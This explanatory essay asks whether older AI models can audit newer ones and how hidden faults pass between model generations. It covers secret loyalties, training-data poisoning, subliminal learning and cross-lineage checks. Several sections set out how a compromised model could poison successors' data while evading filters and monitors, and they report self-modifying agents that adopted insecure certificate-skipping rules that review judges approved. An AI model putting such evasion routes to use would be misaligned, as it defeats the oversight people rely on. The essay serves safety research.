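The tests on Mythos Preview suggest that an older model falls behind more in provoking bad behaviour than in recognising it. A company could therefore reduce the problem by using a new model as investigator and an old one as judge. But the judge would see only the situations the investigator created, so a dishonest investigator could avoid creating revealing ones. Running a second set of sessions with an old investigator, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, gives some protection.

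A company's choice of a single auditor depends on two probabilities. Let *d* be the chance that an honest auditor finds a fault in the target, and *q* the chance that, if the target has a fault, the auditor is also compromised and will conceal it. The chance of catching the fault is then *d* × (1 − *q*).

Suppose an old model has a *d* of 40% and a *q* of 1%, so it catches about 40% of faults. A new model with a *d* of 80% and a *q* of 10% catches 72%, which makes it a much better auditor even though it is less trustworthy. With these invented figures, the old model is better only if the new model's *q* is above about 50%. A *q* that high would be implausible if faults arose separately in each model, but not if a faulty model could pass its fault on to the models it helps to make.

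## The case that a compromised model can corrupt its successors

An auditor is most likely to conceal a fault it shares with the model it audits, and a model that helped make its successor could easily have given it the same fault. Sceptics think a hidden fault could spread this way through a company's whole line of models. An early model could pass it on through the training data it wrote, the answers it graded or the code it contributed, and the next model could do the same. Every later model would then be suspect, and so would every clean audit, because the auditors would come from the same line.

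Better auditing doesn't solve this problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a predecessor has a 2% chance of being compromised. If it is compromised, it passes its fault to its successor 90% of the time and approves whatever it audits. If it is sound, its successor still has a 2% chance of some other fault, and the audit catches 80% of those faults. A successor that passes its audit then has about a 2.2% chance of being faulty. If sound auditors caught every fault, that chance would fall only to about 1.8%, because compromised auditors would still approve their own faulty successors.

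If a compromised model passes on its fault only 5% of the time, the same two figures become 0.5% and 0.1%. The sceptics' argument is therefore strong only if hidden faults pass easily from one model to the next.

An attacker outside the company can compromise an early model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used to train R1. The text gave R1 a weakness that let users get around its safety rules. Pliny acted alone, and Banerjee and Aarne expect that a government or a group of insiders could do much worse.

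Even a sound model can pass a fault on to its successor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers a teacher agent that works through tasks on websites to produce examples for training another agent. The attacker tampers with some of the web pages or tools the teacher uses. In one experiment, tampering with 2.3% of this environment put 1,242 poisoned examples into a set of about 54,000. An audit of the teacher would find nothing wrong, because the attacker changed only its environment.

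### From Thompson's lecture to secret loyalties

The comparison with Thompson's compiler attack first appeared in informal online posts. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, on the forum LessWrong, treats a model's weights as a program that nobody can read. Anyone who can change the weights can insert a backdoor, so Thompson's warning would apply even if developers had learned to make AI friendly. The post is mainly about people who tamper with weights. A backdoored compiler could also tamper with the tools people use to inspect it, but according to the post, an AI probably won't be able to hide its weights from a defender in the foreseeable future.

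A thought experiment comes closer to Thompson's self-reproducing compiler. Suppose a tester asks a self-improving AI what future it would like, gets an alarming answer, and tells the AI to correct this in its next version. The AI could change the next version's values, or it could train the next version to give a reassuring answer, keep the old values, and train its own successor in the same way. The tester would hear the same answer in both cases. But the second option requires an AI that understands its own training very well, and the thought experiment gives no reason to think any existing model does.

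*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, discusses a more specific version of this threat, in which a model is secretly loyal to a particular person or organisation, called the principal. The principal could be a government or an executive at the company that made the model. The nearest thing to a public example is xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended.

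An attacker who gives a model a secret loyalty gives it a goal and leaves it to work out when and how to pursue it, rather than choosing the trigger and the resulting behaviour in advance, as with an ordinary backdoor. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, another forum post, summarises a scenario by Tom Davidson in which secretly loyal models take over AI research. They tamper with their own training pipelines so that their successors share the loyalty, and eventually seize power for whoever they are loyal to.

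According to the post, such an attacker would almost always need the loyalty to pass to later models, because a model compromised today will probably be obsolete by the time AI systems hold much power. This need also gives defenders an advantage. A loyal model can favour its principal in many small ways, but to influence its successor it has to interfere with the training data, the training process, the weights or the successor's instructions. Defenders can concentrate on those few places, provided their monitors don't already share the loyalty.

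The attacker also has a reason to wait for a model that can pass on a loyalty by itself. With a weaker model, the attacker would have to plant the loyalty again in every new model and risk getting caught each time. This modestly favours old models as auditors, because the people with the most ambitious plans would have had little reason to compromise them. The argument doesn't apply to attackers who want something simpler, such as a model that writes insecure code.

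### What Mythos Preview would have had to do

In April, Anthropic examined how Mythos Preview might deliberately poison its successors' training data. To give a successor a bad aim that it pursued everywhere, Mythos Preview would have had to do three things at once:

- put in enough poisoned data to change the successor's motives;
- make each example subtle enough that none was clear evidence of tampering;
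- keep the amount of visibly suspicious data too small to prompt an investigation.

It would be much easier to create data for a backdoor that appears only in certain circumstances. But Mythos Preview would still have to write the data-generating code without alerting a monitor. It would also need a trigger that auditors would not happen to use but that would later occur naturally or come from another model as a signal.

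Anthropic gives three reasons to think Mythos Preview would not succeed in corrupting a successor, and rates how much each one helps. It rates the model's apparent lack of motive as "moderate". It rates its own data checks and monitoring as "weak", along with the better safeguards it expects to have by the time a poisoned successor is in use. For backdoors in code, by contrast, Anthropic rates both its monitoring and its other security measures as "moderate", partly because people and models review security-related code much more consistently.

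The data checks are weak because automatic filters cover much but not all of the training data, and regular staff reviews look only at samples. Anthropic expects these checks to catch most attempts to add blatantly harmful fine-tuning data, or large amounts of suspicious data at any stage. They would probably miss a small change to a dataset after the filters had run, although monitoring Mythos Preview's actions might catch it.

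The filters are usually less strict for data used to train monitors, which is worrying because monitors are auditors too. Other researchers reported in 2026 that 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens for harmful content.

Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic doesn't fully control what enters its training data. According to The Next Web, the Claude model that reviewed the company's August risk report pointed out that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training. These failures were accidental, but a company that has them would probably find it hard to keep out data that a capable model had disguised.

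The best-rated safeguard is therefore the lack of motive. Sceptics can fairly object that much of the evidence for it comes from an alignment assessment in which Claude models did most of the questioning and scoring. If the Claude line were compromised, that assessment would be too. The objection is not decisive, because the assessment also drew on real work inside the company, where researchers observed Mythos Preview's behaviour directly.

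Mythos Preview would also have had trouble coordinating the attack. A single session can't produce enough data to give a successor a new goal, so many copies of the model would have to follow the same plan. They could share it only through code, messages and similar channels, which staff and monitors read. Recent models are also poor at inventing secret codes that a monitor can't break. Anthropic thinks somebody would probably notice if such a plan reached hundreds of copies within a few days. Thompson didn't have this problem, because a single executable contained his whole attack.

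Anthropic's analysis covers only deliberate poisoning. It excludes cases where a new model picks up an old model's habits by learning from a wide range of its transcripts, because this involves no misbehaviour by the old model and later safety work can account for the effect. This division is reasonable, but a successor with a fault is no safer for having acquired it by accident.

### Three agents that rewrite themselves

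The most direct test of an AI version of Thompson's attack is in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, which Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno published in September 2026. They used three coding agents from earlier research: the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. Each consists of a language model and the instructions and tools around it. The agent attempts a set of programming tasks, called a benchmark, and looks at where it did badly. It then produces the next generation by editing its own instructions or tools, while the language model stays the same.

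The agents were uncompromised at the start, and the imagined attacker could control only the benchmark. Each of the five tasks in the main benchmark was to write code that fetches something from a website over a secure connection. Such code normally checks the site's certificate to confirm that the site is genuine. In the poisoned version, the test servers had certificates that would fail this check, so a solution could pass only by skipping it. Programmers sometimes have good reason to skip the check on a private test server, but on the open internet, skipping it lets an attacker impersonate the site. The clean version differed only in having valid certificates.

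After several generations, Roesner and Kohno gave the agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each. The tasks involved public sites with valid certificates and didn't suggest skipping the certificate check. The table shows how many of the 30 solutions skipped it anyway. Qwen3.5-397B is an open model from Alibaba, and gpt-oss-120b is an open model from OpenAI.

| Agent | Model inside | After the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
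|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in one run | No run reported |
| DGM, altered by the researchers | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| DGM, altered by the researchers | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
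| DGM, altered by the researchers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs | No run reported |

Hyperagents and SICA had written themselves standing instructions to skip the check, and the DGM had built a tool that produced code without it. Some of the instructions applied only to cases where skipping the check might be justified, but the models followed them everywhere. The seven contaminated agents also skipped the check in tasks mainly about something else, such as installing a software package. They did so in 96% of solutions when the task description mentioned a secure connection, and in 88% when only the web address indicated one.

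### The review committee

A committee of three language-model judges, each with different instructions, reviews every change the SICA agent proposes to itself. All the harmful changes passed this review. In the runs with Qwen, all three judges supported making the new rule "universal and unconditional", and objected only to its complexity and to how the agent had tested it. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the part of the agent that proposes changes noticed the problem, called the rule a "security anti-pattern" and suggested limiting it. The committee asked only for simpler guidance, and the rule remained unchanged.

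Nobody had tampered with these judges. They approved the change because it raised the benchmark score, and they had no instructions to consider security. An uncompromised auditor of AI models can likewise approve a corrupted successor if it judges by the measure that the attacker has exploited.

Roesner and Kohno then added a judge with instructions to veto insecure changes. In the first generation, the benchmark influenced even this judge, which argued that skipping the check was not a weakness because the agent would otherwise fail its tests. About half of the solutions to ordinary tasks were then insecure. In the next generation, the judge objected, and all the solutions were secure. So a reviewer with narrow instructions can help, but this was a single trial.

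### Attempts to remove the fault

To test whether the agents' fault was as persistent as Thompson's backdoor, Roesner and Kohno evolved one contaminated agent of each kind for four to ten more generations on another benchmark. As a control, they also continued the evolution on the poisoned benchmark. The table shows how many of 30 solutions to the ordinary tasks were insecure afterwards.

| Benchmark used for further evolution | DGM, altered | SICA | Hyperagents |
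|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Its clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A benchmark designed to remove this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean version had no effect because it didn't penalise skipping the check. The failure of the general security benchmark is more surprising, since the researchers had added a task about certificates to it. But that task didn't mention a secure connection, so the agents' bad habit often didn't appear and there was little pressure to drop it. The habit returned as soon as the agents worked on tasks that involved a secure connection.

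Only the benchmark that Roesner and Kohno designed with full knowledge of the poison made much difference. Hyperagents was the one system that deleted the bad instruction completely. SICA rewrote it to apply in fewer cases, and the DGM built a second, secure tool but kept the old one and sometimes still used it. Somebody who suspected an attack but didn't know what it was would therefore have had little success with further evolution of this kind.

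### Where the attack failed

In preliminary trials, the original DGM never produced the kind of tool the attack needed. Its instructions were to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks, apparently to prevent overfitting to its benchmark. Roesner and Kohno rewrote those instructions to encourage reusable code, which their hypothetical attacker could not have done. The DGM results therefore show how the attack might work on a differently designed agent. Roesner and Kohno did not need to make such a change for SICA or Hyperagents.

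The results also depended on the model running the agent. The altered DGM built an insecure tool in one run with gpt-oss-120b but never used it, and with Sonnet 4.5 it avoided making the insecure option the default. But the attack fully succeeded against the other two agents when they ran on Sonnet 4.5, so a capable model is not enough to prevent it. In early trials, Sonnet 4.5's greater ability even made things worse, because it found the hidden answers to the poisoned benchmark in the files' version history and learned from the insecure code in those answers.

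Some faults were much harder to plant than others. The researchers first considered five kinds and dropped three after small trials. One of the remaining two resembled Thompson's login backdoor, in that code meant to return a single record would return every record when it received a particular keyword. This mostly failed even when the tests required it. One DGM run produced it in 12 of 30 solutions, while SICA and Hyperagents recognized that the tests required the keyword but never made it a general rule. Another benchmark, about checking digital signatures, worked better. It led to insecure code in 43 of 48 solutions from the DGM, 35 from Hyperagents and 15 from SICA.

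The attack therefore worked best with a common shortcut that programmers sometimes use legitimately, and worked badly with a purpose-built backdoor. The bad instructions behind the certificate fault were in plain text in the agent's own files, where an ordinary code review would have found them easily.

### Copying

Thompson's compiler had to reinsert its backdoor each time it compiled a new version of itself, because the source code was clean. By contrast, each new version of the three agents is an edited copy of the last, so a bad instruction stays until something removes it. The experiments are good evidence that a fault can persist when successors inherit everything by default, but they don't show that a fault can reproduce itself in a successor built from clean materials.

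AI companies fine-tune existing models and also pretrain new ones from scratch. When a company fine-tunes a model, the new model starts with all the old weights, including any fault in them. A model pretrained from scratch doesn't start from the old weights, so a fault in the old model can reach it only through data, grades or code.

Training is also far less exact than compiling. Let *r* be the chance that a fault passes from one generation to the next. If each generation is independent, the fault's chance of surviving *n* generations is *r*ⁿ. For Thompson's compiler, *r* was close to 1 as long as nobody changed the lines it looked for. With an *r* of 0.9, a fault has about a 35% chance of lasting ten generations, and with an *r* of 0.5 the chance is about 0.1%. An imperfect copy could also have a weaker version of the fault, or the same behaviour with a different trigger. But a model deliberately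 pursuing a goal might notice that it had failed to pass on the fault and try again, which a compiler can't do.

### Recognising the successor

An AI version of Thompson's attack could be less fragile than the original in one respect. Rewording a single line of source code could have broken Thompson's attack, but a capable model could probably detect that it was writing training data however staff worded the request.

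The model would still have to pick such requests out from a huge number of ordinary ones and misbehave only on them. This requires skill and planning, but makes the fault easier to hide. A diffuse fault, such as a bias that affects everything the model writes, is easier to pass on because it will be in the training data without the model having to recognise anything. But it is also harder to hide, because users and auditors will see it too.

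Thompson could delete his changes from the compiler's source code, but the data that corrupts an AI model has to be in the training set. If the company keeps a copy of that set, someone can search it later. The search helps only if the bad examples look suspicious, and some traits may pass through data that seems unrelated to them.

### Dilution

A new model learns from a vast amount of material, most of which its predecessor didn't write, but a small amount of poisoned data seems to be enough to plant a simple backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to do so in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The result depended on the number of malicious documents, not their share of the data. In a set of a billion documents, 250 would be 0.000025%. A separate study of 24 models found that larger models learned bad behaviour from small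 amounts of poisoned data more quickly than smaller ones.

Diluting the poisoned tasks with ordinary ones might still have protected the three coding agents. Their benchmarks contained only tasks meant to produce the fault, so every failure pushed the agent in the same direction. Roesner and Kohno say it is an open question whether a few poisoned tasks in a large, ordinary benchmark would have the same effect.

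A simple backdoor also corresponds only to the first of Thompson's two changes, the one that altered the login program. To last for generations, an AI backdoor would need a counterpart to the second change, namely a tendency to poison the next model's data in the same way. Teaching a model to respond to a keyword does not create that tendency. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests that a lasting loyalty would probably take far more data than a simple backdoor, because the model has to learn who its principal is, what that principal wants, and how to act on this in new situations. The amount is unknown, but if it is large, filters that would miss 250 documents are more likely to catch the attempt.

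## Whether hidden traits pass between models of common ancestry

Filters and reviewers can catch bad training data only if something in the data looks bad. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a preference through data with no visible connection to that preference, an effect they named subliminal learning. If serious faults can pass this way, a company could read everything an earlier model generated to train a later one, find nothing wrong, and still train the earlier model's fault into the later one.

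### The original experiment

Cloud and colleagues started with two copies of the same model. They told one copy, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue short lists of random numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

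In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in which an owl-loving teacher continued the list 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. In one of their own runs, a student trained on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. Such a student may also mention its animal when answering everyday requests, such as one for a short story.

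Models can pass on harmful traits as well as harmless ones like a preference for an animal. In a version of the experiment from *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a misaligned teacher wrote the numbers used to train its student, and 29.55% of the student's answers were then misaligned.

Cloud and colleagues also asked other models to find the trait in the data, and none of their methods worked. But they saw no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models.

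### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this pattern. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher acquires its trait in one small training step that changes its weights by Δ_T. Let *J* describe how much the model's output on a given input changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's output on that input then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ_T.

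Training the student to copy the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

`Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T`

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together shows whether the student has moved towards the teacher:

`Δ_T · Δ_S = η |J Δ_T|²`

A square can't be negative, so the student moves either at least partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. For example, if a model has two weights, with Δ_T = (0.1, 0.3) and *J* = (2, −1), the teacher's output changes by 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.3 = −0.1. Copying that output changes the student's weights by η × (−0.2, 0.1). The student's first weight moves opposite to the teacher's, but the dot product of the two models' weight changes is η × (−0.02 + 0.03), which is positive.

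This is true for any input, so even meaningless numbers can be used. The teacher's step also reduced its error on its own training task, so a student that moves in the same direction tends to improve at that task without being trained on it.

The square appears only because both models have the same *J*. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a small network that reads handwritten digits. If the student starts from different weights, its *J* is different and the product can be positive, negative or zero. The gap between the two models' outputs then also includes every other difference between them, and the trait may be a tiny part of that gap. Only closely related models therefore seemed to be at risk.

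However, the theorem covers only one small step. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) points out that it establishes whether a trait can pass, but not how much of it will. The theorem also doesn't guarantee transfer between unrelated models, but it doesn't prove that such transfer is impossible.

Kitkana and Arora's *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tested whether the argument holds over many training steps. Their network had ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to recognise digits and the student only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student recognised an average of 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

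On about 78% of the steps, the student's updates pointed very slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component wherever it appeared, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs just as well. So a very weak effect, repeated over many steps, was enough to pass on the skill.

### What carries the trait

The theorem doesn't explain how lists of numbers can pass a love of owls from one language model to another. An early suggestion was that some words and numbers are entangled, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer continued without the entangled numbers. They traced most of it to a few divergence tokens, the places in the lists where teachers with different favourites would have written different numbers. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly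 removes the effect.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student acquires the preference by learning a steering vector, a fixed pattern that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They found that telling a model to love cats has much the same effect as adding such a vector, and that a student trained on numbers that model wrote learns a similar vector. When they deleted the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Preferences for some animals also failed to pass to students, and these were animals whose vectors could not change the original model's preferences. Different models represent the same concept in different ways, so if this account is right, transfer between them should be weak.

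Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, give a larger role to accidental connections in the model. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer of the trait became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. Noise should have weakened the transfer if meaningful associations, such as one between cats and the number nine, carried the trait.

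Both accounts imply that the student has to share the teacher's quirks, but they disagree about the steering vector. Hadley and Gultepe found one in the student only when they had given the teacher its preference with a vector. When they used an instruction instead, as Blank and colleagues did in their main experiments, they found little trace of one. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, since the two teams used different models and extracted their vectors differently. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a vector directly on the instructed teacher's numbers, and it did not reliably reproduce the preference, which is harder to attribute to measurement.

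Hadley and Gultepe compare the teacher to a nearly random network, in which instructions about tigers and lions need not produce similar data. This fits poorly with *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), which found that related traits clustered together in all 30 conditions tested. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of the evaluations, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. An auditor who knows of a fault in an earlier model should therefore test its successor for similar faults as well as the same one.

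Students can also pick up a cruder version of the teacher's trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) compared students of teachers that loved cats with students of teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, the first group named a cat in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, against 8% for the original model. The students had picked up the topic but mostly not the teacher's attitude to it. For the colour crimson, though, the teacher's attitude did make a large difference. A secret loyalty requires a particular attitude to a particular person, so it may be harder to pass on than a fondness for cats.

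### A dispute about fine-tuning

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. A number called the rank limits the addition's complexity. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was strongest at middling ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Transfer was also fragile. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none.

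Feng and colleagues found a different pattern when they chose the best learning rate for each rank, with transfer falling steadily as the rank rose. At 25,800 lists, a student whose weights were all trained still named the cat only 3% of the time. Full training did produce transfer with far more data, so a company that trains all of a model's weights may still have reason to worry. Repeating a small set of lists did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

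So full training seems to increase the amount of data the effect needs, but not to prevent the effect. This offers only modest protection to a company whose older models write a lot of training data.

### Changing the ancestry piece by piece

"The same model" means the same initial weights, the same training text in the same order, and the same design. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied these separately in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers had trained many versions with controlled differences.

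The researchers gave each teacher its preference by fine-tuning it on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the chosen animal. The teacher then wrote number lists. The researchers trained a student on 10,000 of these lists and measured the probability it gave to the animal's name at the end of 50 new sentences. They trained each control student the same way, but on numbers from a model without the added preference.

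Tang and colleagues tried many training settings for every pairing of teacher and student models. For each pairing and animal, they counted the runs that scored higher than the best control from any setting. This test is demanding because a single control that scores high by chance raises the threshold for all the runs. The table gives the share of runs that passed and, for those runs only, the median rise in the animal's probability over the matching control.

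| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

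Every kind of pairing showed some transfer. For Pythia models with different initial weights and data order, 5,010 of 26,879 runs beat every control. When Tang and colleagues randomly shuffled the treated and control labels, the count was 586 or lower in 95% of shuffles. The transfer is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, and none of the shared properties is strictly necessary for it.

But the effect was far weaker between different models. Fewer than 20% of the runs in the last four rows beat every control, and the typical rise in those runs was a few points at most. A few rises were much larger, including one of 61 points between Pythia models that shared neither initial weights nor data order.

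The shares depend on which training settings the researchers tried, so they are not the chance that a real successor would inherit a trait. The Pythia rows also mix animals in different proportions. The decline is clearer for dogs alone, with shares of 96%, 54%, 28% and 14% in the first four rows.

When the teacher and student were the same OLMo model, the student passed the test in 86% of runs, with a median rise of 9.6 points. Students that shared the teacher's initial weights but had different training text passed in 37.4% of runs, and those that shared neither passed in 36.5%, so sharing initial weights gave no detectable advantage. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires the teacher and student to be nearly identical when the student's fine-tuning starts. Two models that began pretraining with the same weights may have very different weights by the end of it.

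Records of ancestry can also be wrong. Some of the released Pythia models were supposed to have different initial weights, but Tang and colleagues found that the weights were the same, so they had to train their own models.

### Teachers that grade the student's text

A predecessor can influence its successor without writing any of the successor's training data. In on-policy distillation, which was used to train the Beam model, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of how misalignment passes through benign data, describes a teacher's full set of probabilities as a richer channel than samples of the teacher's text.

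When Tang and colleagues used this method on Pythia models, every student had a stronger preference than its control, and the effect was not consistently larger when the teacher and student came from the same model. The preference also passed in 26 of 30 pairings between models of different sizes or families. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up more of the preference from a different model than from a teacher made from its own base model.

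This weakens the idea that distant ancestry protects against transfer, but the transfer here was also easier to explain. The text mentioned no animals, but the teacher's probabilities still included one for the word "bear" at every position. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely next words, removing 43 animal names from the comparison greatly reduced the transfer, and almost eliminated it between a smaller Pythia teacher and a larger student. A company could check the teacher's probabilities for such a bias, but it would have to think of that specific bias first.

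### Earlier and later snapshots

Tang and colleagues also ran the number experiment with snapshots from different points in pretraining. Early snapshots passed little to copies of themselves. Transfer then rose sharply, at a different point for each model. The models developed the ability to pass on a preference separately from the ability to pick one up. In one Pythia model, numbers generated by the snapshot at step 85,000 affected later snapshots more than they affected that snapshot itself.

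A company might test a predecessor's data by training a copy of the predecessor on it and looking for changes. These results show that such a test can make unsafe data look safe, since the successor may pick up traits more readily than the copy. Transfer between finished models also depends on which model is the source. In the on-policy experiments, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights but picked up little from any of them.

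All this evidence comes from small models, and most of the detailed experiments used one with 160 million weights. The traits were preferences for animals, with a few tests on trees and colours. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after fine-tuning long enough to damage the student's general language ability, but OLMo students lost very little of theirs. Tang and colleagues measured only a single step from teacher to student, so they did not test whether a trait would survive several generations.

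### Looking for a trait nobody can read

Auditors can't find the trait by reading the numbers, but counting how often each number appears may help. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only their overall frequencies. These still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, though only 5–36% in OLMo. Much of the signal in the Pythia models was therefore in the frequencies, which an auditor could compare with those in an unbiased model's output. The comparison might show that something was different, but not what. It may not work on larger chat models, where earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the transfer.

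Ordinary prose is easier to check for hidden traits. In a related effect called phantom transfer, a teacher model's answers to everyday questions can pass its preference to other families of models, even after the answers are filtered. Feng and colleagues report that people and AI judges can often identify the preference by reading those answers closely. The kind of transfer that crosses between families most easily may therefore also be the easiest to detect by reading.

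An auditor can also examine the student instead of the data. Amjith and colleagues translated the changes in a student's weights into words and identified the trait of nearly every student without seeing the training data. This method requires the weights from before and after fine-tuning, which a developer has. The result is encouraging, but the traits were concepts such as "cat" and "purple", which correspond closely to single words.

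Conditional behaviour is harder to find. Madl tested sycophancy, here a tendency to agree with false statements, and removed the words that signalled agreement or correction from what the student had to learn. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency, and four kinds of audit missed it in two families of models. The audits included checks for unusually likely words, which work well on simple preferences. Madl warns that a check designed for one kind of trait gives false assurance about another.

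Prevention has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues cut misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45% by limiting how far the student could move in the direction of the trait during training, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. But they had to know the trait to find its direction, so a company can't use this method against an unknown fault in an earlier model.

### Sharing a trait and overlooking it

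Real successors share ancestry with their predecessors to different degrees. If a company fine-tunes the successor from the same base model as the predecessor, the two are close to the case where transfer was strongest. If it pretrains the successor from scratch on new text, they are closer to the case of the unrelated Pythia models, although the predecessor may have written some of that text. An outside auditor can't tell from a new name or version number which of these happened.

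Even if a trait passes between models, the predecessor may still be able to report it. A model that prefers owls can still count how often another model mentions them. For an audit to fail, the auditor must also ignore, excuse or conceal the trait. These experiments measured the students' own preferences and behavior, not how they judged other models.

The danger probably depends on the trait. A judge that tends to agree with users might well score another model's flattery as good manners, because the trait affects its standards. A preference for owls does not affect a judge's standards, and a backdoor might not either, unless the trigger appeared in the transcripts or the backdoor included an instruction to protect other copies. A company can test this by having the predecessor audit transcripts in which people have already identified the trait, and checking whether it misses more instances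 than an auditor without the trait does.

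## Whether auditors from another lineage make different mistakes

An auditor should ideally come from a different lineage than its target, so that the two don't share a fault. Diverse double-compiling similarly uses an unrelated compiler to expose a compromised one. If someone plants a backdoor in one company's training data, a model that another company trained on different data should not have it, so an attacker would have to compromise both companies to corrupt both models. A model from elsewhere also has no particular reason to excuse a kind of sabotage that the target learned to excuse from its predecessor.

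*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this idea to screen training data. A small reference model answers the prompts in the dataset, and a large difference between its answer and the recorded one suggests poisoning. The reference model needs less than a tenth as many weights as the model being trained. The method works only if the same attacker hasn't compromised both models.

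An outside model can also help find backdoors in a finished model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a clean reference model to reproduce a suspect model's internal activity on harmless inputs, then looks for inputs where the two still differ. Two backdoors in one of Alibaba's Qwen models remained detectable when the reference was a Llama model from Meta, but the signal was much weaker than with another Qwen model. An outside reference is therefore less likely to share the suspect's backdoor, but it also matches the rest of the suspect's behavior less closely.

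### Checking code with several models

McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, considers a version of Thompson's attack in which a compromised model puts backdoors into the code it writes. His proposed defence is to have several models each write a solution to the same request. Every solution then gets a score from all the models that did not write it, based on how probable each of them finds each successive fragment:

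`score = −(average log probability per fragment, averaged over the other models)`

A low score means that the other models assign the code a high probability, and the user takes the solution with the lowest score. If one model has inserted something malicious, the others should assign it a low probability.

McDanel assumes that the models' origins differ enough that they don't all share the same hidden fault, and that the malicious part is fairly large compared with the whole solution. To see why size matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary fragments have an average log probability of −0.5 and a backdoor takes up five fragments at −6 each. In a solution of 20 fragments, the backdoor raises the score from 0.5 to about 1.9, which stands out. In a solution of 500 fragments, it raises the score by only 0.055, and two solutions without backdoors could easily differ by more than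 that.

McDanel reports no experiments, and the method would probably miss some faults, however large. The coding agents that Roesner and Kohno corrupted skipped a security check, as programmers often do. Other models have been trained on plenty of code like that and might classify it as normal.

### Twenty-seven programs

Engineers relied on this kind of independence long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its flaps, and disconnected the system if the programs disagreed for too long.

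The expected benefit depends on the programs failing independently. If they do, and each of two programs fails on one case in 1,000, both should fail on only one case in a million. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students at universities in Virginia and California. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

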